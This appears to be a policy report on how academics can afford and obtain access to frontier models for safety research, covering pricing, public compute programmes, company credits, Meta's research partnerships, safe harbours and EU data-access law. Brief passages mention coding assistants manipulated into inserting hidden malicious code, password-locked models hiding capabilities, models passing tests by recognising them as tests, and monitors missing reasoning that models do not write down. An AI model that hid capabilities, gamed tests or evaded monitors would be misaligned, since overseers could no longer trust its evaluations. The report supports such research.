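Suppose a lab wants to know how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. It writes 100,000 test conversations of 2,000 tokens each, and the model answers each one with 1,000 tokens. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the lab pays $1,600 for the conversations and $4,000 for the answers. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount for large batches of requests that don't need immediate answers. The page predates Fable 5.2, but if the discount still applies, the total falls from $5,600 to $2,800.

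Tests of long tasks are more expensive. If a model reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 during one task, a run costs $20. The roughly 1,000 runs that METR uses to estimate a time horizon would then cost $20,000. Anthropic charges much less for text that the model has recently processed, which could cut the total to about $6,000.

If the lab also wants to see what happens inside the model as it gives in, it needs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with about 753 billion parameters, runs on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Yotta Labs (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rent of an H200 at $6.88 an hour in late November, or about $55 for all eight. Assuming the machine generates 2,000 tokens a second, it would finish the answers in 14 hours for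 about $765. But the lab also pays rent while its staff install software, fix mistakes and repeat runs, so a week's rental of about $9,250 is a more realistic budget.

The strongest open-weight model of the summer, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, is much harder to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Yotta Labs, which sells computing power, recommends at least 64 chips. It reaches full speed only on newer chips such as the B200, which rents for $9.52 an hour. Thunder Compute, which also sells computing power, estimates that the model takes up about 1.56 terabytes of memory. That is far less than 64 chips hold, so a lab willing to work slowly could probably use fewer. Moonshot also runs K3 on its own machines for customers, at $3 and $15 per million tokens, but those customers can't see the model's internals.

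| Way of running the study | Rate | Cost | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, standard price | $8 and $40 per million tokens | $5,600 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2, if half price applies | $4 and $20 per million tokens | $2,800 | No |
| Kimi K3 on Moonshot's machines | $3 and $15 per million tokens | $2,100 | No |
| GLM 5.2 on eight rented H200s for a week | $55 an hour | $9,250 | Yes |
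| Kimi K3 on 64 rented B200s for a week | $609 an hour | $102,400 | Yes |

Rents vary a lot between providers. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 an hour for a group of chips that includes the H200 along with older and cheaper ones, so a lab that compares providers might pay well under $55. For the newest chips, the median rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. A lab that budgeted a grant two years ago would therefore get less than half the planned hours on the newest chips.

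Buying hardware is cheaper than renting it for a lab that keeps its machines busy. In 2024, a machine with eight A100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, cost less than $200,000, while reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. But a university that bought that machine could now fit GLM 5.2 on it only in a compressed version with less precise weights, and could not fit Kimi K3 at all.

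### What academics have

Those 2024 prices come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which also reports a survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Only 10 per cent had access to the H100, then Nvidia's newest chip for data centres, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. For 41 per cent, the university's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which rules out any model too big for a single machine. One professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming-class GPUs.

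The survey had a small sample and spread by word of mouth and social media. It is also old, but Allen and Taufer still relied on it in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026), so there may not be a better one.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best newer evidence. It examined 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 lead authors. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, the same number as in the earlier survey. Only about a sixth of the papers stated how many GPUs they used, and a comparison of 140 papers with their authors' own accounts found that 46 per cent of the authors had used more GPUs than their papers reported.

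Hao and colleagues also found no strong relationship between the number of GPUs and whether the senior author worked at a university or a company. This result covers only work that companies chose to publish, and developers don't submit their largest training runs to conferences, so the gap in computing power could still be large.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Roughly half went to research and training. If OpenAI had divided that half equally among 5,000 employees, a hypothetical figure chosen to be high, each would have had about 174 H100s. A typical academic had four chips, usually older models.

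The gap in computing power between universities and industry is also growing. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) puts the annual growth of university clusters at 18 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for national machines and 78 per cent for industry. At those rates, universities would have 2.3 times as much computing power after five years, and industry 18 times as much. Candidates for academic jobs have noticed the gap, and EDUCAUSE Review's *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* (2026) describes university leaders who dread being asked about their computers.

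Universities also differ greatly in how much they spend on computing research. Allen and Taufer report that between 2024 and 2025, this spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile of American doctoral departments, but hardly changed at the 25th percentile. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of this research, made about 20 per cent fewer new grants in its 2025 financial year. A system that used university labs to check auditors would probably depend on a few rich universities.

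More chips don't guarantee better research, as *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) argues from papers at leading language-processing conferences. Hao and colleagues found that papers with more computing power tended to get more citations, though famous institutions have more of both. For safety work, it matters more whether a lab can run the relevant experiment at all. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that four A100s could train a model with one billion parameters in 18 days, but would need 170 days for one with 6.9 billion. Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger than the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Academics can't reproduce the training of a model that size, but they can still query it, fine-tune smaller ones and study their internals.

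### Public computing programmes

The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. It connects researchers with computers, data and models from federal agencies and companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Academics, teachers, students, start-ups and small businesses in the United States can use it. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

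GovExec (2026) reported that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming a permanent part of the NSF's research infrastructure. In September the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre will run a national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing power. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* explains that the award can't pay for research or new infrastructure. The programme will still depend on machines that agencies and companies contribute. By comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which is about $35 million every eight hours.

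The NSF has not published the share of NAIRR's resources that goes to safety research. Its *NAIRR at 2 years* features five projects, two of them relevant to safety. In one, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while appearing to work normally. The other is a shared tool for studying model internals. The remaining three are about farm pests, cancer treatment and untying knots. NAIRR is a general science programme, so safety labs have to compete for its resources with projects in fields like these.

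The NSF can shrink or end NAIRR by itself until Congress establishes the programme in law. Representatives Obernolte and Beyer proposed a permanent NAIRR in the CREATE AI Act of 2025. The later Great American AI Act draft would also establish it in law, according to Rep. Trahan's office, whose summary mentions no funding for it. The draft would create a testbed programme in which national laboratories, NAIRR and outside groups could evaluate AI systems together. The laboratories would normally charge for their share of the work, so a university without a grant might not be able to afford to take part.

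An older NSF programme, ACCESS, gives researchers time on national supercomputers, from small allocations with quick approval to large ones they must compete for. Allen and Taufer found that from 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive universities accounted for 71 per cent of users of these national resources and about three-quarters of the computing time. The award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027. The Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory has started running language models on its own supercomputers for researchers across the country (Collins, 2026, *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science*).

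Other governments have built more public hardware for the purpose. The largest machine in Britain's AI Research Resource, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to H100s, about 0.3 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A Swiss researcher told Khandelwal and colleagues about a plan for 10,000 H100s to serve all the country's universities. The European Union's AI factories, centres built around public supercomputers, also serve academics but are meant mainly to help start-ups and small companies. California's public cluster, CalCompute, is still a plan. SB 53 set up a group to design it and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027.

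### What companies give researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic each offer free credits for safety research, normally $1,000. At Fable 5.2's standard price, $1,000 would pay for about 18 per cent of the study in the table.

OpenAI reviews applications for research credits every three months. The credits expire after a year and work only with public models. A researcher who changes university cannot transfer unused credits and has to apply again, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

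Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives researchers free credits to use its models, and the company decides on applications once a month. According to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the programme includes neither non-public models nor fine-tuning. It also gives no exemption from the company's usage policy, so a researcher who uses the credits to try to jailbreak a model may lose their account. Anthropic can exempt people who already work closely with one of its employees, but this favours researchers with contacts at the company over critics it doesn't know. Other jailbreak researchers can apply to the company's bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults.

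Anthropic and OpenAI are more generous to scientists who use AI than to those who study it. Anthropic's programme for scientific research offers up to $20,000 in credits, according to UBC's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025), or up to $20,000 a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*. In November 2026 OpenAI expanded a programme that will give up to 200,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT, according to its announcement, *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. A chatbot subscription is useful for writing code or reading papers, but poorly suited to a controlled experiment with 100,000 conversations.

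| Programme | What researchers get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits for a year | Public models; ordinary usage rules |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Usually $1,000 in credits | Public models; no fine-tuning; ordinary usage rules |
| Thinking Machines safety grants | Up to $50,000 in credits for fine-tuning | Open-weight models |
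| Anthropic safety fellowship | About $60,000 in computing power over four months | Only for people Anthropic selects as fellows |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Free remote access to model internals | Open models |

The two larger sums show that companies can support serious experiments. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites work on safeguards that survive further training, and on models that learn to exploit errors in how their trainers score them. The figure for Anthropic's fellowship comes from Granted, a grant-listing company, which also estimates the total value at more than $75,000 per fellow, including a stipend. A fellow gets many times what an outside applicant gets, but depends on Anthropic for income and computing power.

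None of these programmes lets an ordinary academic examine the internals of a leading closed model. OpenAI's four embedded assessors get closer, but NPR reported that their access is much narrower than the company had promised.

### A shared tool for studying internals

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts large open models so that researchers can study them without running their own copies. A researcher sends NDIF a short program specifying which activations to read or change, and gets the results back. A lab could use this to find the activations that differ when a model drops a correct answer to agree with a user, alter them, and see whether the model then keeps its answer. If it does, the lab has evidence that those activations help cause the behaviour rather than merely accompany it.

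Northeastern University runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) with the national supercomputing centre in Illinois. The National Science Foundation has provided $9 million, according to Granted, and American researchers can use NDIF for free. By comparison, renting a machine to run GLM 5.2 for a week would cost a lab $9,250.

The largest model NDIF advertises in *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024. Researchers can request others, but NDIF's hardware limits their size, and closed models are unavailable. The tool's creators would like researchers to have access to closed models too. Bau Lab presents the approach as a compromise between open and closed models, because researchers can change how a model runs "without taking custody of the underlying model". A developer could use the same kind of interface to let academics remotely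 query models on its own servers.

### Whether open-weight models are good enough

Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, change it in the middle of a study or veto the results. Researchers can also publish everything another lab needs to repeat the work. Hao and colleagues found that papers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most. In July 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3 finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. If academics can download a model almost as good as the best closed ones, they seem to have little reason to spend months asking a company for permission.

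This argument works for many research questions but fails for some of the most important ones. A model that is just behind overall can be far behind in a dangerous skill. K3 trailed the leading closed American models in UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of cyberattack ability, and a few months later two newer OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy network, which even GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. A lab that had tested only K3 would probably not have seen this coming. The delay may also get longer. EconoTimes reports that American limits on advanced computing could stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more.

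A closed product also includes more than a model. Fable 5.2 comes with filters that block or reroute requests, and Anthropic monitors how people use it. Nobody can measure how well these safeguards work by attacking an open-weight model such as GLM 5.2. Downloading a model's weights also doesn't reveal how the developer trained it. A few projects, including one that the NSF and NVIDIA support at the non-profit institute Ai2, publish the training data as well. Researchers there can trace a model's answer back to similar passages in the data, which they can't do with most open-weight models. These fully open models are good for studying how behaviour arises in training, but they are not at the frontier.

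### Which findings carry over to the strongest closed models

Of the findings from research on open models, methods transfer best to closed ones. If an academic lab uses an open model to develop a better way of detecting deception from activations, a developer or embedded assessor can try it on a closed model. They still have to check that it works, because another network may represent the same concept in a different place. Findings about faults in tests also transfer. If an open model can pass a safety test by recognising it as a test, the test is badly designed for any model at least as capable.

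A study of an open model can also prove that something is possible. Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models to show that testers who only write prompts can badly underestimate a model's capabilities. Testers of closed models should take that possibility seriously, but the experiment is not evidence that any particular closed model has hidden capabilities.

Applying a rate measured in one model to another is much riskier. Suppose GLM 5.2 abandons its correct answer in 12 per cent of the lab's conversations. Fable 5.2 was trained differently, and its rate could be 2 per cent or 30. Whether an effect appears at all may also depend on the set-up. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Thinking Machines wants grant applicants to find out which effects of this kind are specific to particular experiments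 and which are general properties of fine-tuning.

Reassuring results from open models are the least safe to apply to closed ones. If an open model can't carry out an attack, a stronger model still might. If monitors catch an open model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning, they may miss the same misbehaviour in a newer model that writes down less of its reasoning, as the newer models in Transluce's experiment did. Alarming results are more useful, since an open model that can help build a weapon is dangerous regardless of what closed models can do.

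Researchers can check some findings cheaply by giving open and closed models the same prompts. The 100,000 conversations cost at most $5,600 on Fable 5.2, and a random tenth of them would be enough to estimate the rate to within about one percentage point. A pattern that appears in several open models from different companies and in the closed model's answers is probably not specific to one set-up. But two models can give the same answers for different internal reasons, and checking for this requires access to the closed model's activations.

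## Terms on which partnerships with companies give academics independent access

Academics can examine the activations of a closed model only if its developer lets them, and the developer may not like what they find. Social scientists who study Facebook have had a similar problem for years, because Meta owns Facebook and holds the data. Meta has tried two large partnerships with universities, and there are detailed records of what went wrong in both.

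### The 2020 election study

Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Some users stopped using the platforms for a while. Others saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the order set by Meta's algorithm. The researchers then looked for changes in what these people saw and believed.

Professors Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*, the founders of Social Science One, an earlier partnership, had recommended them to Meta, and the two recruited other members of Social Science One. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual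 independence" and took no pay from the company.

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent more than 500 hours observing Meta's 2020 US election research partnership as its official rapporteur. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think others should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". He explained his reasons to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

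The academics controlled the design of the studies, the interpretation of the results and the wording of the papers. But Meta paid for the research, could stop work on privacy or legal grounds, and refused to let the academics invent new features to test. It also kept the raw data. The academics could check the code and watch on a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it, but couldn't analyse the data on their own computers.

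The academics also had to know what to ask for. One team wanted data on who followed whom and believed Meta had refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have had network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or reticence. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

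Meta influenced the order of publication too. Its researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first, which they expected to show the smallest effects. There were innocent reasons for this, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. Still, the first four papers, published in July 2023, led to many headlines suggesting Facebook was not to blame for polarization. The team planned 17 papers, but Tech Policy Press's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists only six, the latest from December 2024.

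### A news feed that changed during the experiment

One of the first four papers compared Facebook's ordinary feed with the chronological one. It found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ordinary feed, which suggested that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

But Meta had made 63 temporary changes to the algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the paper did not report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate dataset to estimate the effect of these changes. After election day, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent.

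By a rough calculation, if the changes caused that entire fall and applied throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown only about 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If they applied only from election day, for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the figure would be about 32 per cent. Both figures are imprecise because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently and the amount of misinformation was probably changing anyway. But the paper's result came from an unusual version of Facebook that Meta later withdrew.

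Editors at *Science* raised doubts about how people were using the paper but saw no need to correct it. Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The academics had registered their plans in advance, which limits researchers' freedom to pick convenient results afterwards, but nobody had required Meta to register changes to its algorithm.

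Bagchi and colleagues could check the result only because Meta had already given researchers another dataset through Social Science One, and Meta had no say over their analysis.

### Social Science One

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One in 2018, just after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) describes the dilemma facing academics who want to study a company's data. They can stay independent and publish what they like, but without seeing enough of the data, or they can work as consultants, who see it but need the company's permission to publish.

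They solved this by dividing these rights between two groups. A few senior academics signed confidentiality agreements with Facebook, were entitled to whatever information they needed, and gave up the right to publish from it. After peer review of the proposals, they decided which outside researchers would get data. The outside researchers saw less but could publish without Facebook's approval. Eight foundations with differing politics paid into a common pool, so no grant came from Facebook or from any one foundation. If Facebook withheld information, the senior academics were supposed to say so publicly.

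Facebook then failed to deliver the data on time. By August 2019, 83 scholars had won grants but had received only part of the promised data, and some couldn't do their research at all. Nelson (2019) announced in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* that the foundations recommended closing the project unless the rest arrived by 30 September. Facebook told BuzzFeed News that it had close to 20 employees on the project and that the technical work was harder than it had expected.

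In December 2019 Social Science One's chairs and European advisers publicly called the situation "untenable" and reported that funders had begun to withdraw. The data arrived after a wait of almost two years. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data omitted American users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. By then researchers had published papers based on the data, and an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* describes one team's attempt to find out how the error affected its results.

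Social Science One had better rules than the election study on who selected the researchers and who paid them. But it had no way to make Facebook keep its promise, other than embarrassing the company.

### What a sound partnership needs

*Researchers choose the questions.* The right to design a study is of little use if the company decides which data the researchers can use. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a later project in which Meta gives four labs data on teenage users but forbids them to ask what content the teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that content close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw in their feeds, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers. The four labs cannot look for that effect, however they design their analysis.

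*A neutral body selects the researchers, and the money does not come directly from the company.* Researchers differ in their methods and expectations, so a company can influence a field without asking anyone to change a result. It only has to fund those whose work tends to suit it. Those researchers then publish more, get promoted and later review other people's papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection and cite heart research, where drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to make certain drugs look safe. Disclosing the funding doesn't solve the problem, because each study may be honest.

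Researchers should keep their access even when a company dislikes their findings. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the group reported a rise in hate speech on the platform. It also told some academics to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. A partnership should therefore run for a fixed term, and someone other than the company should decide whether a researcher has broken the rules.

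*Versions stay frozen.* The election study shows the problem with studying a system that the company can change, and AI developers can change their models' safeguards at least as easily as Meta changed its feed. A developer should keep the tested version available until other researchers have had time to repeat the work, and should log any changes to the filters around it. Downloadable models meet this condition without any agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek even releases copies of its models saved during training.

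*Publication needs no approval, though the company can read a paper first.* King and Persily point out that traditional partnerships between companies and university labs often let the company review a paper before publication but not veto it. Meta's power to object on privacy grounds was legitimate, but an independent person could have judged the objections.

Facebook gave researchers data that left out half of its American users, which suggests that partnerships also need someone to verify what the company supplies. Social Science One's advisers asked for outside auditors to do this. An AI developer could likewise accidentally give academics the wrong version of a model or an incomplete set of transcripts.

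These conditions come from only two main cases, both involving the same company, and no partnership has tested all of them together. Research also suffers if the terms are so strict that companies refuse to take part. But each condition addresses a problem that distorted or delayed studies.

### Protection for researchers the company did not choose

Most academics will never join a formal partnership. They can study public models through ordinary accounts, but a company's terms of service may forbid necessary tests, such as jailbreaks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied protected works, which cost the artist hundreds of dollars in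 lost subscriptions.

Researchers have proposed two protections. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith. American law gives companies possible grounds for such lawsuits, including statutes against unauthorised computer access and getting round copyright protections. Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company also promises not to close these researchers' accounts, or promises to restore any it closes by mistake.

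In return, researchers would stay away from other people's data, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They would keep dangerous details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The protection depends on how researchers behave, so a company's critics qualify on the same terms as anyone else. For this to work, the company can't be the only judge of whether researchers acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic each made that judgment alone under their policies at the time.

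The technical promise is harder to keep because a company can't easily tell a researcher's jailbreak from a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or NAIRR, the American computing programme, approve researchers and issue their access keys, so that the company could trace any misuse to the institution responsible. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. A company could still choose only friendly intermediaries, so Longpre and colleagues want NAIRR to help select them. Their other suggestion is to let researchers appeal against a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer.

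A 2025 follow-up addressed how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. It grew partly out of a workshop where the security company HackerOne argued for adapting cybersecurity methods, according to Cohen and Sherrets in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. Security researchers have standard ways to report a weakness to a software company and agree on when to publish it. But someone who finds that a prompt makes a chatbot give dangerous advice may not know whom to tell, and the same prompt may work on several companies' models.

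Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI read an early draft of the 2024 paper and extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the limits remained unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The broadest adoption so far is the safe harbour in the EU's code of practice, which most leading American developers, but not Meta, signed later that year.

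HackerOne launched a standard AI safe harbour in January 2026. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that voluntarily adopt it promise not to sue researchers and to support them if somebody else does. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which older promises to security researchers often left out. CyberScoop found that OpenAI and Anthropic keep tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI chooses the members of its red-team network and decides what to ask them, and some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports publication of flaws but asks researchers to coordinate the timing.

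A safe harbour protects what researchers can already do with a public model. It doesn't give them activations, training records or internal transcripts.

### A legal right to data in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further by letting a regulator order a company to share non-public data. It covers the same large platforms and search engines as the Act's audit duty.

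Researchers apply to the national regulator for the Act, called the Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or ways of reducing them, and they must promise to publish the results free of charge. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established, often Ireland, makes the final decision and sends the request to the company.

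The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. In either case it must propose an alternative. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide.

The European Commission's detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. They set up a shared application portal, require companies to publish an overview of the data they hold, and let the coordinator demand safeguards such as a secure computing environment. The overview should help academics learn what they can ask for, which they didn't know in Meta's election study. The coordinator has 80 working days to reject an application or turn it into a request to the company. If the company objects and the coordinator has to reply, it could take about five months before any data arrive.

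Early enforcement concerned a simpler duty in the same article, to let researchers use public data. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made this too difficult. In December it fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstruction of researchers. These cases show that some companies resist even modest requests, but also that a regulator can fine them, whereas Social Science One could only complain. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that delays and poor data could still be a problem under the Act.

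Because ChatGPT is now among the services covered, academics could, for example, seek data on how often it gives harmful advice to young users. But the right covers data about a service. It provides no money and gives researchers no clear power to fine-tune a model, examine its activations or test one that OpenAI uses only internally.

### Public bodies between companies and universities

The closest AI equivalent of Social Science One's common pool is the Alignment Project, an international fund that UK AISI created for independent research on keeping AI systems to their intended aims. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to it in February 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Because a public institute runs the fund, researchers don't have to please OpenAI to get a grant.

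OpenAI contributes money, however, and reserves deep access to its models for selected third-party assessors. A grant holder can study alignment in general but may be unable to test whether a result holds in OpenAI's best model. The money is also meant for research on reducing the risks from misaligned AI, which may exclude a project to check OpenAI's own safety claims. UK AISI needs OpenAI's cooperation to test unreleased models, so it has some reason to avoid a quarrel. The arrangement would be more useful as a check if a fixed share of the fund went to replicating companies' published results, with outside reviewers choosing which ones.

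In the United States, NAIRR separates companies from applicants in a similar way. A researcher can get company credits through a public programme without knowing anyone at the company. But the companies choose whether to donate and what to offer, so NAIRR can't require them to provide a frozen model or access to its internals. CAISI's agreements with developers give university labs no access of their own.

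| Arrangement | Who selects the researchers | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science One | Senior academics, after peer review | Eight foundations | Facebook's data came late and incomplete |
| Meta election study | Two academic leads | Meta paid for the study but not the academics | Meta held the raw data and altered the feed |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's research credits | The company | The company | Public models only, under ordinary usage rules |
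| Alignment Project | UK AISI | A public fund with donations, including from OpenAI | No deeper access to OpenAI's models |
| NAIRR | A public programme | Federal agencies and companies | Companies decide what to contribute |
| Article 40 | National regulators | Researchers find their own funding | Covers data, not experiments inside a model |

Google DeepMind may come closest to combining money with access. The Future of Life Institute, relying on a grant-listing website, describes a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year and may give recipients access to models and research infrastructure. But the access is subject to agreements with the company, so its value to a critic would depend on the terms of those agreements.

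UK AISI and CAISI could offer the missing combination by hosting academics in their secure facilities for a fixed period, if the developers agreed. A law that gave a public body the right to test models could extend that right to university researchers the body had vetted.

### The companies' objections

Security is the most serious objection, because a stolen frontier model is far more dangerous than a leaked table of Facebook links. An intermediary can vet researchers, keep them in a secure room or limit them to remote queries, and suspend anyone who breaks the rules. But it can't remove the risk, and each additional institution with access adds to it. Deep access should therefore go to a small number of projects that need it, and the rest should rely on a safe harbour.

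Companies also object to the cost of supporting outside researchers, which can be substantial. Facebook assigned close to 20 people to Social Science One and still missed its deadlines. An intermediary can reduce this cost by negotiating a single agreement for every university, screening applications, and building tools that many projects share. It should also consider the researchers' costs. The academics in the election study refused Meta's money and used their own institutions' resources for assistants and public relations, which Wagner noted that scholars in many other places could not afford to do.

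A developer may worry that an applicant also advises a rival or is about to join one. The intermediary can ask applicants about their recent and expected jobs and current funding, and exclude those with a direct conflict. King and Persily's senior academics could also turn down a proposal that touched on trade secrets or secret litigation without revealing the reason. That protects the company, but it could keep researchers away from the most important subjects. For example, California is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI might want to rule out any study of the attack. An intermediary should at least publish how many proposals it rejects on such grounds.

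Finally, companies fear that people who don't understand their systems will produce misleading results. This fear is reasonable, since an academic could easily mistake a refusal by a filter for a refusal by the model. The intermediary can have engineers answer technical questions during the study, give the company a few weeks to point out errors, and publish the company's reply alongside the paper.

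The company can mislead the public too. When the first election papers came out, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to evidence that its platforms alone did not cause harmful polarization. Wagner thought this went beyond the findings, and *Science* also objected. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested. An intermediary could write that delay into the agreement, so that researchers would not have to argue for it each time.
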